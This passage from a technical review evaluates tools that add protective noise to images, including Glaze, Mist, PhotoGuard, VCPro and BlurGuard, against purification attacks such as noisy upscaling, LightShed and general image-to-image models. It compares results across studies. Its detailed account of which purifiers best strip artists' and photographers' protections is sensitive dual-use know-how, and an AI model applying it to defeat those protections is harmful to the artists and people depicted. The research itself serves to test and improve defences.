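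Visible marks can sometimes be removed too. An editing model that can generate a wedding around two heads can also fill in the area under a logo. But the published file doesn't contain what the logo covers, so the model has to invent it. This hardly matters for a patch of sky, but an invented face may not look like the person photographed. A mark's protection therefore depends on how much of what the misuser wants it destroys, and noise within 8/255 destroys very little.

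### The test by Hönig and colleagues

Hönig and colleagues reported the most thorough test with human raters in a 2025 machine learning conference paper. They protected work by ten artists with Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Five of the artists were historical, including Edvard Munch and Edward Hopper, and five were contemporary artists whose styles the base model could not already imitate. The researchers limited the Mist and Anti-DreamBooth perturbations to 8/255 and ran Glaze at its highest setting. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures and generated images for ten prompts.

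Raters on Mechanical Turk compared two images generated from the same prompt, one by a model trained on protected art and the other by a model trained on the unprotected originals. Five raters judged each pair, choosing which image had higher quality and, separately, which better matched samples of the artist's style. The success rate is the share of votes for the image from the model trained on protected art. A rate of 50% means raters had no preference and no protection is left, while a rate near 0% means the protection works very well.

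The researchers tried four kinds of purification: random noise alone, DiffPure, noisy upscaling and IMPRESS++. Noisy upscaling adds noise to the picture, then enlarges it with a model trained to handle noisy pictures. IMPRESS++ extends an earlier method, IMPRESS, which looks for a nearby picture that the encoder and decoder reproduce faithfully. Attacks on the encoder depend on the protected picture not being reproduced faithfully, which gives a purifier an error to correct.

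The table averages the success rates for quality and style over all ten artists.

| Purification | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 26.5% | 14.2% |
| Random noise | 25.9% | 32.5% | 28.2% |
| DiffPure | 28.8% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| IMPRESS++ | 30.4% | 31.6% | 34.5% |
| Noisy upscaling | 44.5% | 40.5% | 43.5% |

With noisy upscaling, the median success rate across artists was above 40% for every protective tool. IMPRESS++ was the most complicated method and the only one that needed access to the generator's weights, but it did worse than noisy upscaling. A forger with little technical skill could therefore have used noisy upscaling, the best method, with software that existed before the protective tools came out.

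A little protection remained, as raters still preferred the image from unprotected art in almost 60% of votes on Glaze and about 56% on the other two tools. Hönig and colleagues also report a "best-of-4" result, which uses the most successful of the four methods for each prompt. Imitations based on protected art then received 54% to 58% of votes, and Hönig and colleagues conclude that the best imitations are on average indistinguishable from those based on unprotected art. But they picked the best method for each prompt using the same votes that they then counted. If each vote had an independent 35% chance of favouring the protected side, picking the best of four tallies of five votes would give about 57%. The results for noisy upscaling alone are better evidence.

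Results varied widely between artists. For one contemporary artist protected with Glaze, noisy upscaling reached only 12% on quality and 30% on style. The model imitated this artist poorly even from unprotected work, so Glaze may explain little of the low scores. On average, noisy upscaling worked about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%). This answers the objection by Glaze's developers in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) that purification has little effect for artists the base model doesn't already know.

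The raters were not artists. Most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study that exposed weaknesses in the tools. Artists might have noticed differences that the raters missed, but ordinary art buyers probably resemble the raters more than they resemble artists.

### Why Glaze's own tests gave a different answer

Shan and colleagues had reported that Glaze still protected artists more than 85% of the time against countermeasures including random noise, compression, denoising and upscaling. Three differences probably explain most of the gap.

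The two studies judged protection differently. The artists in Shan and colleagues' survey called the protection successful when the imitations were poor, so damage from the purification itself also counted as success for Glaze. Hönig and colleagues compared each imitation with what the same model produced from unprotected art, so a generally weak model did not make the protection look strong.

The fine-tuning also differed. The script that Glaze's developers shared used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although their paper names version 2.1, and it produced much worse imitations even from unprotected art. Hönig and colleagues calculated from the original Glaze survey that their success rate without purification should be at most 10%, but it was 26.5% with the script they wrote themselves.

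Finally, the purification in Glaze's tests was weaker than the version Hönig and colleagues used. Shan and colleagues compressed the picture before enlarging it, and the enlarging model magnified the traces of compression. Hönig and colleagues replaced the compression with random noise, which the model had learned to remove. With this change, the countermeasure that had failed became the most effective one. Similarly, Mist's developers found that DiffPure failed against their tool, but they had tested it with an outdated, low-resolution model.

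Glaze's developers confirmed in their reply that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. Their main objection was that it also removes part of the art. The added noise forces the model to replace many pixels with estimates, so removing more of the protection also removes more of the detail that the forger wants to learn. They found the damage worst on faces, textured art and high-contrast art, and the protection weakest on smooth, flat-colour styles, as one would expect from the simple model above. However, they first tested their own version of the method, and later acknowledged that the researchers' code produced better images. In the rater study, the lost detail lowered the forger's style score by only a few percentage points.

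The developers then released Glaze 2.1, with what they called short-term tweaks against noisy upscaling, and promised a stronger update. They illustrated its effect with sample images instead of a rater study. *GLEAN* (2024) describes a removal model trained on pictures protected with version 2.1 and reports promising results against that version. The Glaze developers later announced version 2.2 mainly for its support of new graphics cards.

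### Learning to recognize the pattern

Once a protective tool is public, a network can be trained to recognize its noise from pairs of images before and after protection, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had shown for face recognition. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to tools for artists. Its network predicts the perturbation in a picture, uses this prediction to detect whether the picture is protected, and subtracts the predicted perturbation if it is.

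According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy. Detection alone is enough to defeat Nightshade, because a company that trains a base model can discard suspicious pictures. If all of LightShed's errors were missed images, about 2 in every 10,000 poisoned pictures would get through. Shan and colleagues needed roughly 100 poisoned pictures to poison one concept, so artists would have to publish around 500,000 to get that many into a training set. Removal matters more against Glaze, because a forger who wants to copy a particular artist can't simply discard the protected pictures.

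Detection works because the noise has a regular structure. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, found that the patterns from Glaze and Nightshade follow the picture's content and concentrate along its dominant directions, whereas random noise would spread evenly. Artists who apply both tools to the same picture for extra safety make the protection easier to detect.

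A network trained on particular protective tools may perform poorly on other tools or on new versions. In a later comparison using images protected with Mist, viewers preferred images generated from clean pictures to those generated from LightShed's output in more than 85% of pairs. The same team used purifiers that were not trained on any protective tool.

### General-purpose image models as purifiers

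In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026), Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues gave protected pictures and a short written instruction to ordinary image-to-image models, which they had not adapted to any protection. Their eight case studies cover six schemes, because three of them concern the same scheme, Mist, and compare this approach with specialized attacks on it. The schemes include three watermarks and SIREN, a perturbation meant to show later that someone trained a model on the picture.

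| Scheme | What the researchers measured | Before purification | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable (against face manipulation) | Reconstructed faces that match the person | 0% | 78% |
| Mist (against style mimicry) | Images with Van Gogh's style among a classifier's top three guesses | 1% | 75% |
| SIREN (tracing of training data) | Generated images traced to the protected pictures | 100% | 2% |
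| PRC (watermark) | Watermarks detected | 100% | 26% |
| Tree-Ring (watermark) | Watermarks detected | 100% | 68% |
| VINE (watermark) | Watermarks detected | 100% | 88% |

The three schemes that try to prevent or trace misuse did worse than two of the three watermarks, Tree-Ring and VINE. Tree-Ring changes the content of the image, and VINE hides its signal in coarse patterns, which redrawing tends to preserve. But VINE concentrated its signal near the edges, so a very slight crop lowered detection to 7%.

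The results use the best of several instructions for each scheme, which slightly overstates how well the attack works. On UnGANable, the success rate varied between 63% and 78% depending on the instruction's wording. Even simple blurring reached 63%, so this scheme was already fragile. Against Mist on the Van Gogh test, the general model reached 75%, while INSIGHT, a specialized attack guided by a photograph of the protected picture, reached 48%.

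The researchers also ran a small user study on Mist, in which models learned to depict cats from protected pictures. Participants preferred the results when the pictures had first been purified with GPT-4o, OpenAI's image model, rather than with noisy upscaling or LightShed. In more than 80% of pairs, they also judged the GPT-4o results better depictions than those of models trained on clean pictures. But they didn't rate the results from unpurified Mist pictures significantly worse than those from clean ones, so the study is better evidence of the quality each purifier leaves behind than of how much protection it removes. A purifier that leads to more attractive cats may also replace part of an artist's style with its own, which would matter to a forger.

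Pleimling and colleagues then tried to build protection that would survive purification. For UnGANable, they ran a purifier after every step of the search so that the next step could account for the purifier's effect. They tested this on 17 pictures whose protection they had previously removed, and about three (17%) now withstood purification. The search made almost no progress after its first four steps. A similar attempt with SIREN failed, as purification lowered the detection rate from 99% to 0%. These were quick modifications of existing tools, and one was tested on very few pictures. They show that adding a purifier to the search is not an easy fix, but they don't rule out a better design.

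### What survives at different budgets

In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested whether purification makes protected pictures editable again, using six protections and 2,100 editing tasks. They built their stronger purifier, EditorClean, by training a general editing model on ordinary photographs with artificial noise, without any protected pictures. The table shows how close the edit of each protected picture came to the edit of the original, measured as PSNR in decibels.

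| Protection | 8/255, not purified | 8/255, purified | 16/255, not purified | 16/255, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 17.3 | 19.4 | 15.7 | 18.5 |
| AdvPaint | 15.7 | 19.7 | 13.8 | 19.4 |
| DiffusionGuard | 16.4 | 19.4 | 15.2 | 19.3 |
| Mist | 16.1 | 19.4 | 14.6 | 17.9 |
| PhotoGuard | 16.1 | 19.4 | 14.7 | 17.5 |
| SDS | 17.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 | 19.1 |

Purification also changes unprotected pictures, which scored 19.6 dB after being purified and edited. At 8/255, pictures with any of the six protections scored within about 0.2 dB of that figure, so by this measure no protection remained. At 16/255, pictures protected by the two encoder attacks, PhotoGuard and Mist, still fell about 2 dB short, so the larger budget preserved some of the protection. Stronger purifier settings closed part of this gap, raising both to about 18.3 dB.

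Purification also restored personalization. When models were personalized on three artists' work that had been protected with Mist at 8/255, a classifier recognized the right style in 1% of generated images. The share rose to 90% after JPEG compression and to 99% after EditorClean, which is about the same as without protection.

Zhao and colleagues point out that when protective noise fails against a new editor, the consequences go further than when an adversarial image fails to fool a new classifier. An editor that is unaffected by the noise still redraws the picture, and its output may no longer contain the noise. Someone who prefers that editor can therefore remove a picture's protection without meaning to, then edit the result in any program.

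Park and colleagues trained their tool, PDM, to withstand light processing by scoring its noise after a randomly chosen treatment, such as JPEG compression or resizing. They then purified pictures protected at 12/255 and fine-tuned a model on them. The table gives their face scores for ten people, where lower scores mean better protection.

| Purification | No protection | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak | PDM |
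|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.321 | 0.070 |
| JPEG compression | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.338 | 0.123 |
| Halving the size | 0.415 | 0.404 | 0.339 | 0.176 |
| WebP compression | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.404 | 0.221 |
| Noisy upscaling | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.411 |
| General image-to-image model | 0.389 | 0.410 | 0.376 | 0.373 |

JPEG compression alone removed almost all of PhotoGuard's protection. Many websites compress pictures on upload, so an image could lose this protection before anyone who might misuse it sees it. PDM did much better, partly because its training included random treatments. Without them, its score after JPEG compression worsened from 0.123 to 0.209. PDM also kept some protection after WebP compression, which was not used in its training.

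None of the tools compared still protected a picture after a model redrew it. After noisy upscaling, pictures protected with PDM scored 0.411 and unprotected pictures 0.408. The scores after the image-to-image model differ by only a few hundredths, which could easily be chance with ten people. Park and colleagues suggest including such purifiers in PDM's training. This would be feasible because PDM is trained only once, but they don't know whether the resulting noise would survive purification.

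### Small budgets and moving first

Let Q(δ, P) be the quality of the misuser's result when the owner uses the perturbation δ and the misuser uses the purifier P. The owner wants Q to be low and the misuser wants it to be high. Because the owner chooses first, the misuser can pick the best purifier for the published picture. In theory, the misuser can never do worse this way than by committing first:

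min over δ of max over P of Q(δ, P) ≥ max over P of min over δ of Q(δ, P)

The left side is the outcome when the owner moves first, and the right side is the outcome when the misuser does. The inequality holds for every budget. A larger budget gives the owner more perturbations to choose from, which can lower both sides, but the owner still moves first.

The experiments separate the effect of the perturbation budget from that of the purifier fairly well. Zhao and colleagues changed the budget while using the same purifier, and some protection that failed at 8/255 survived at 16/255. Pleimling and colleagues tested different purifiers on the same protected pictures. They matched 63% of the faces protected by UnGANable to the right person with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 78% with the newer Stable Diffusion 3. On the PRC watermark, switching from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the newer FLUX model lowered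 detection from 88% to 26%. Someone who had saved a protected picture would have gained this advantage just by waiting for a better model.

The small perturbation budget creates three weaknesses: a clean picture lies close to the published one, the published file still contains nearly everything the misuser wants, and most of the noise is too fine to survive redrawing. These weaknesses would remain even if the owner could change the noise after seeing each new removal method. For example, a website that replaced the noise in its pictures every week would still publish files close to a clean version.

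The disadvantage that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues described in 2021 arises only because the artist must protect an image before the forger chooses how to attack it, so it remains even if the artist accepts heavy, visible noise. The forger can still try several purifiers and keep the best result. A larger perturbation may, however, force the purifier to destroy more of the picture to remove the noise.

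In their reply to Hönig and colleagues, Glaze's developers reject the conclusion that imperfect protection is worse than none. They compare Glaze to antivirus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways around them. They expect artists to update the tool and protect their pictures again. The comparison works for new pictures, which an updated Glaze can protect, but it works less well for pictures that are already online, because a forger who saved 20 of the old versions already has enough to train a model.

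## Protections that spend the visibility budget differently or give it up

An ℓ∞ limit allows the same maximum change at every pixel, whether or not people would notice it there. Some protections keep the noise faint but concentrate it where people are less likely to see it, or shape it into coarser patterns that purifiers are less likely to erase. Image owners can also accept a visible change, or rely on the companies that run or release generators to provide part of the protection.

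### Putting noise where people notice it less

Texture hides noise that would stand out on smooth skin or a flat sky. IMPASTO, introduced in *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models*, uses this to decide where to put noise. It combines five simple models of the just-noticeable difference (JND), which estimate the smallest change a viewer can detect at each point. The models are based on brightness, local contrast, spatial frequency and two measures of how much the values in a small patch vary.

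The result is a map M with a value for each pixel, from near 0 where changes are hardest to see to near 1 where they are easiest. IMPASTO works as an add-on to tools such as PhotoGuard and adds a penalty to their objective:

(|M₁δ₁|ᵖ + |M₂δ₂|ᵖ + … + |Mₙδₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The designers use p = ∞, so the penalty equals the largest weighted change. A change of 16 levels in a patch of gravel with M = 0.25 therefore gives the same penalty as a change of 4 levels on a cheek with M = 1.

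When noise covered only the central part of a painting, such as a face, the personalized model could still learn the style from the rest, so IMPASTO puts some noise everywhere. It also penalizes increases in LPIPS, again weighted by the map, and coarse changes that would show from a distance. Another penalty uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to keep the picture close to the phrase "Noise-free image".

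Weaker noise nearly always looks better, so a fair comparison needs equal protection. IMPASTO's designers adjusted the strength of each tool until the imitations had similar FID scores. On paintings, adding IMPASTO to PhotoGuard then lowered the DISTS score from 0.181 to 0.158, where lower means closer to the original. The improvement was larger on cartoons (0.249 to 0.206) and smaller on one set of face photographs (0.270 to 0.255).

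It is less clear that the JND models cause the better appearance. When the designers used only the map penalty and replaced the JND map with a random one, DISTS barely changed, from 0.171 to 0.170. Both maps suppress about the same total amount of noise. The measured benefit of the JND map was stronger protection at about the same image quality, with an FID of 287 compared with 278 for the random map. People may see a difference between the two maps that DISTS doesn't measure. Sixty participants preferred pictures made with IMPASTO to those made without it, but they did not compare the JND map with the random one, and their preference doesn't show that the noise was invisible.

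Protection also varies widely between pictures. In a test of PhotoGuard on 20 artworks, some gained no protection. IMPASTO tries to account for this by running the original and the protected picture through a few denoising steps and adjusting the noise according to how much the results differ. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this adjustment, first describing a large difference as a sign that a picture is easy to protect and then as a reason to strengthen the noise. On cartoons, estimating each picture's difficulty from the denoising results gave an FID of 157.7, while measuring it by training a model on the picture gave 162.5.

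An owner may care about only part of a picture, such as the face in a holiday photograph. Mi, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations*, built VCPro for this case. The owner marks a region, for example with an automatic segmentation tool, and VCPro searches for noise that raises the denoiser's error inside the region and lowers it outside:

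J = ‖(n̂ − n) ⊙ m‖₂² − ‖(n̂ − n) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₂²

Here m is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. The noise may still fall anywhere in the picture. When the researchers confined it to the region, it became more visible there.

VCPro also looks for the smallest change that does enough damage, instead of the most damaging change within the budget. It minimizes

c · D(x, x + δ) − J

where D measures how much the coarse structure of the picture has changed and c sets how much weight this gets. Fine noise adds little to D, so the search favours it. Because of this term, VCPro doesn't use a larger budget in full. Raising the limit from 4/255 to 16/255 lowered the PSNR by only about 4 dB, from 36.5 to 32.6, whereas a tool that always used the same share of its budget would have lost 12 dB.

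Fifty people compared photographs protected with VCPro to photographs protected with five other tools, all at 8/255, and voted for the better-looking one or a tie. The researchers then trained DreamBooth models on the protected photographs. The table gives results for one of their two sets of faces. LIQE measures the quality of the whole generated picture from 1 (bad) to 5 (perfect), and the face score measures that of the face alone. Lower values in both columns mean better protection.

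| Compared with VCPro | PSNR | Votes won by VCPro | LIQE of generated pictures | Face score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected originals | – | 11% | 3.95 | 0.38 |
| Mist | 32.5 dB | 90% | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 32.4 dB | 88% | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| MetaCloak | 32.1 dB | 88% | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| SDS(−) | 32.9 dB | 71% | 2.74 | 0.33 |
| PhotoGuard | 33.2 dB | 68% | 1.26 | 0.27 |
| VCPro itself | 35.3 dB | – | 2.06 | 0.21 |

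Images protected with VCPro clearly look better than those from the other tools, but the noise is still visible. The unprotected originals won 64% of the votes against it on these faces and 77% on the other set. VCPro protects the whole picture less than most rivals do, partly by design, because it leaves the background alone. It has the best average face score, but scores varied by about 0.3 from picture to picture, far more than the differences between the tools' averages.

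Mi and colleagues also report that participants recognized about 97% of the pictures as synthetic when DreamBooth was trained on photographs protected with VCPro. This is a weak test of protection, because a picture can look synthetic and still show who the person is. Their table doesn't include the same rate for models trained on unprotected photographs.

### Coarser noise that survives processing

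IMPASTO and VCPro both steer their noise away from coarse patterns and into the fine detail that compression and redrawing remove most easily. At equal image quality, IMPASTO protected paintings better than PhotoGuard by 4.9 FID points, but a slight blur reduced that advantage to 1.1 points. With VCPro, JPEG compression raised the face score from 0.21 to 0.29, and a stronger blur raised it to 0.31. The score without protection was 0.38, so compression and blurring each undid about half of VCPro's effect on faces.

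Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, take the opposite approach and blur the noise. They start from the fact that in a typical photograph, the power of a pattern falls roughly with the square of its spatial frequency, so patterns twice as fine have about a quarter of the power. PGD noise adds a lot of power at high frequencies, where the photograph has little, so it stands out in the spectrum even when people can't see it in the image.

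They argue that an ideal purifier would search near the published picture for the most natural-looking image. If the original is more natural than the protected version, the purifier can find the original. To resist such a purifier, a protected picture would have to be at least as natural as the original, which is a different requirement from being invisible.

BlurGuard tries to come closer to this in four steps.

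1. Divide the picture into regions, such as sky, grass and dog, with a segmentation model.
2. Give each region r its own blur strength σᵣ, and adjust these strengths on random noise until adding the blurred noise changes the picture's spectrum as little as possible.
3. Search for a perturbation δ with PhotoGuard's encoder objective, plus a penalty on the frequency band whose power has changed by the largest factor.
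4. Publish

   x + Σᵣ mᵣ ⊙ blur(δ, σᵣ)

   where mᵣ is 1 inside region r and 0 outside.

Kim and colleagues tested the result against a misuser who applies seven purifiers to each picture, including JPEG compression, noisy upscaling, IMPRESS and DiffPure, and keeps the most successful output. The test used 80 photographs and a budget of 16/255. A higher FID and a lower LPIPS are better for the image's owner.

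| Tool | LPIPS of protected picture | FID before purification | FID after the best purifier | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 0.34 | 202 | 92 | 46% |
| AdvDM | 0.36 | 256 | 98 | 38% |
| Mist | 0.35 | 234 | 91 | 39% |
| SDS | 0.30 | 189 | 91 | 48% |
| BlurGuard | 0.21 | 116 | 108 | 93% |

BlurGuard keeps 93% of its effect after purification, but it starts with much less, so it ends up only about ten FID points ahead of AdvDM. Kim and colleagues show examples where edits of purified pictures from the older tools look nearly identical to edits of the originals. An FID in the nineties may therefore mean little protection, and BlurGuard's 108 isn't far above that. Combining the blur with Mist's objective worked better, raising Mist's worst-case FID from 91 to 138 at about the same LPIPS. When the researchers used Textual Inversion to imitate five artists, however, Mist without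 blurring reached a worst-case FID of 194, higher than BlurGuard's 182.

BlurGuard's noise was also the least visible by every similarity score in the table's experiment, partly because blurring weakens noise. If noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel reduces its typical size to about 28% of the original. PGD can partly compensate by choosing noise that survives the blur. BlurGuard's average PSNR of 31.1 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 7 levels, compared with 10 for PhotoGuard. However, Kim and colleagues rely on scores for this comparison, and 7 levels of noise are easy to see in many photographs, especially once blurring has made the pattern coarser.

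Redrawing an image most readily removes the fine-grained noise that people tend to overlook. Blotches several pixels wide are more likely to survive, but they are easier to see.

Very gradual changes might avoid the conflict, because people are also fairly insensitive to slow shifts in brightness and models are unlikely to remove them. But in a 512 × 512 colour picture, patterns that repeat no more often than every 100 pixels have only about 250 adjustable numbers, compared with 786,432 for unrestricted noise. That may be enough to carry a short message, though disrupting a large network with so few is probably much harder.

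The VINE watermark shows both the promise and the difficulty of coarse patterns, since it mostly survives redrawing but not a slight crop. The older purifiers that Pleimling and colleagues tried left at least 97% of the watermarks detectable. The crop that defeated VINE removed only 0.7% of the picture, a border of one or two pixels at a width of 512 pixels. VINE's changes are concentrated along the picture's edges, where they were also visible on close inspection. Pleimling and colleagues still recommend research on coarse patterns, because this weakness comes from where VINE's signal is placed. A designer would have to spread the signal over the whole picture without making it visible.

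Owners can use IMPASTO, VCPro or BlurGuard without anyone's cooperation, but all three compute noise on a surrogate model. Noise that VCPro computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 protected faces just as well against version 2.1, and BlurGuard's noise also worked across these versions. The two versions share an encoder, so this is an easy test of transfer. Rearranging the noise within a picture doesn't by itself make it effective against models with a new encoder, such as Stable Diffusion XL.

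### Accepting a visible change

An owner who tolerates visible noise can choose a larger budget. With VCPro at 16/255, Textual Inversion could no longer produce a face, while at lower budgets it produced one with altered features. The budget also affects how much of the protection survives purification. Kim and colleagues tested BlurGuard without the spectrum penalty in the search, and its worst-case FID was 29 at 4/255 and 114 at 16/255.

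Even visible noise does not guarantee protection. At a budget of 12/255, none of the tools that Park and colleagues compared protected faces after noisy upscaling. Mi and colleagues also consider the budgets of 11/255 and 17/255 used in earlier papers generally unacceptable to people who post photographs of their faces, although many artists accept visible noise on their work. They mention as a possible benefit of strong noise that odd textures in a generated picture can suggest that someone trained the model on protected images. That evidence disappears if the misuser purifies the protected images before training.

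An ordinary watermark covers part of the picture instead of disrupting a model. How much it protects depends on its opacity and position. A logo with 30% opacity leaves 70% of the contrast beneath it, which a model can use to reconstruct the picture without the logo. If the same logo appears on every picture in a portfolio, software can also estimate its shape by comparing them. An opaque logo leaves nothing beneath it to recover, so an editor has to invent what it covers.

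An opaque mark protects a likeness only if it covers the face, which also hides the face from visitors. A mark of reasonable size does little to prevent style mimicry, because the rest of the painting still shows the artist's palette and brushwork.

Posting at low resolution also removes information permanently. A picture at half the width and height has a quarter of the pixels, and a model that enlarges it can only estimate the missing detail. This protects the sale of large prints fairly well but does much less against personalization, which needs only enough detail to learn a face or a style. When Park and colleagues halved the size of unprotected portraits, a model trained on them reproduced the faces as well as one trained on the full-size versions.

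These measures need nobody's cooperation, and they don't depend on guessing which model a misuser will choose, because hidden or discarded detail is unavailable to every model. Newer models do fill the gaps more convincingly, however. Researchers who develop protective noise rarely compare it with a watermark or a smaller file on the same pictures, so owners willing to accept visible damage have little evidence about which kind protects best.

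### A check by the service that receives the picture

Purification changes the published file, and a company that runs a generator could refuse files that someone has changed. To make such changes detectable, Li, Zong and colleagues propose Anti-Tamper Perturbation (ATP) in *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation*. ATP combines protective noise with a hidden message that, unlike an ordinary watermark, is useful only if processing destroys it.

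ATP divides the image into small blocks and converts each into frequency coefficients, much as JPEG does. A random mask assigns some coefficients to the message and the rest to the protective noise, so the two don't overwrite each other. A trained network writes the message, and a version of PGD computes the noise. Converting the coefficients back spreads both over the same pixels, which makes it hard to remove one without the other.

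When someone uploads the picture, the service's decoder tries to read the message. If the message is intact, the service accepts the picture, and the protective noise spoils the result. If too many bits are wrong, the service rejects the request.

ATP's budget also limits coefficients instead of pixel values, because Li and colleagues clip the coefficients to keep the noise out of those that carry the message. In a block of 8 × 8 pixels with every coefficient free to change, a limit of ε on each coefficient would let a single pixel change by almost 7ε. A budget of 8/255 on coefficients therefore doesn't guarantee that every pixel stays within 8/255 of its original value, so evidence about visibility under the usual 8/255 pixel limit doesn't apply to ATP.

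Li and colleagues report that ATP achieved a 100% protection success rate against purification. That rate counts rejected requests as successes, so it shows that the check detected the purifiers they tested, not that the noise survived them. The result also depends on how the service treats pictures that never carried a message. If the service accepts them, a purified picture might pass as an ordinary unprotected one. If it rejects them, it has to turn away almost every photograph now online, as well as protected pictures that a website has recompressed on upload, and it would probably lose many honest customers.

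The owner also needs the check to run on every service a misuser might choose. A misuser who trains a model at home avoids the check. Li and colleagues leave this case out, arguing that it isn't the service's responsibility and that it requires high-performance computing. The second reason is weak for personalization, which an old consumer graphics card can handle. Against a misuser at home, the owner has only the protective noise, which can be removed by purifying the image as usual.

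### Models trained to recognize the noise

Developers who release a model could instead train it to respond to protected pictures. The noise then only has to be recognizable to the model, which takes a much smaller change than disrupting how a model reads the picture. Kang and colleagues tested this with the Mist variant limited to 2/255. Its protected pictures had an average PSNR of 45.1 dB and an LPIPS of 0.010, far closer to the originals than pictures from most other tools.

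One approach retrains the encoder and part of the decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to reconstruct a high-contrast pattern in place of any protected picture, while handling other pictures as before. To measure protection, the researchers edited each picture with and without the noise and computed the LPIPS distance between the two results. The distance was 0.225 with the original model and 0.751 with the retrained one.

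Anyone who downloads the model can also retrain it. Kang and colleagues simulated a misuser who uses the public protection tool to make pairs of clean and protected pictures, then trains the encoder to treat both alike. One pass over 73 Monet paintings removed the protection. The distance fell to 0.121, below the original model's, probably because the encoder had also learned to ignore Mist's noise.

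To resist this, the researchers repeatedly simulated such an attack during training and adjusted the weights so that the model would still respond to the noise afterwards. Simulating only three to five steps of the attack didn't help, but adding the effect of a full pass over the training pictures did. In the table, fidelity is the PSNR between the retrained and the original model's reconstructions of unprotected pictures.

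| Model | Distance before attack | After 20 passes of the attack | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| With short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
| With long simulated attacks | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

The more resistant model makes ordinary pictures worse for everyone who uses it. Its reconstructions typically differ from the original model's by about 13 levels (a PSNR of 25.7 dB). Their fidelity to the pictures themselves is 24.7 dB, down from 27.2 dB with the original model. The artist's published picture stays almost untouched, but people who have nothing to do with the artist get less accurate edits. A company would need a strong reason, such as a legal duty, to release such a model.

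Kang and colleagues also tested the resistance against only one attack, which changed only the encoder and was not tuned against their defence. In a second training run, the distance remaining after 20 passes was 0.495 instead of 0.622. They describe the gain as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security". They did not test purification. A redrawing model that removes noise at 8/255 may well remove a 2/255 trigger, and the retrained model would then treat the picture as an ordinary one.

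The method also assumes that the misuser cannot get the original encoder and decoder. This assumption fails for every model already released without this training, including the version of Stable Diffusion in the experiment, because a misuser can put the original parts back. The proposal could therefore help only with future models that companies release solely in the protected form. Against any other model, the owner has only the ordinary effect of Mist's noise at 2/255.
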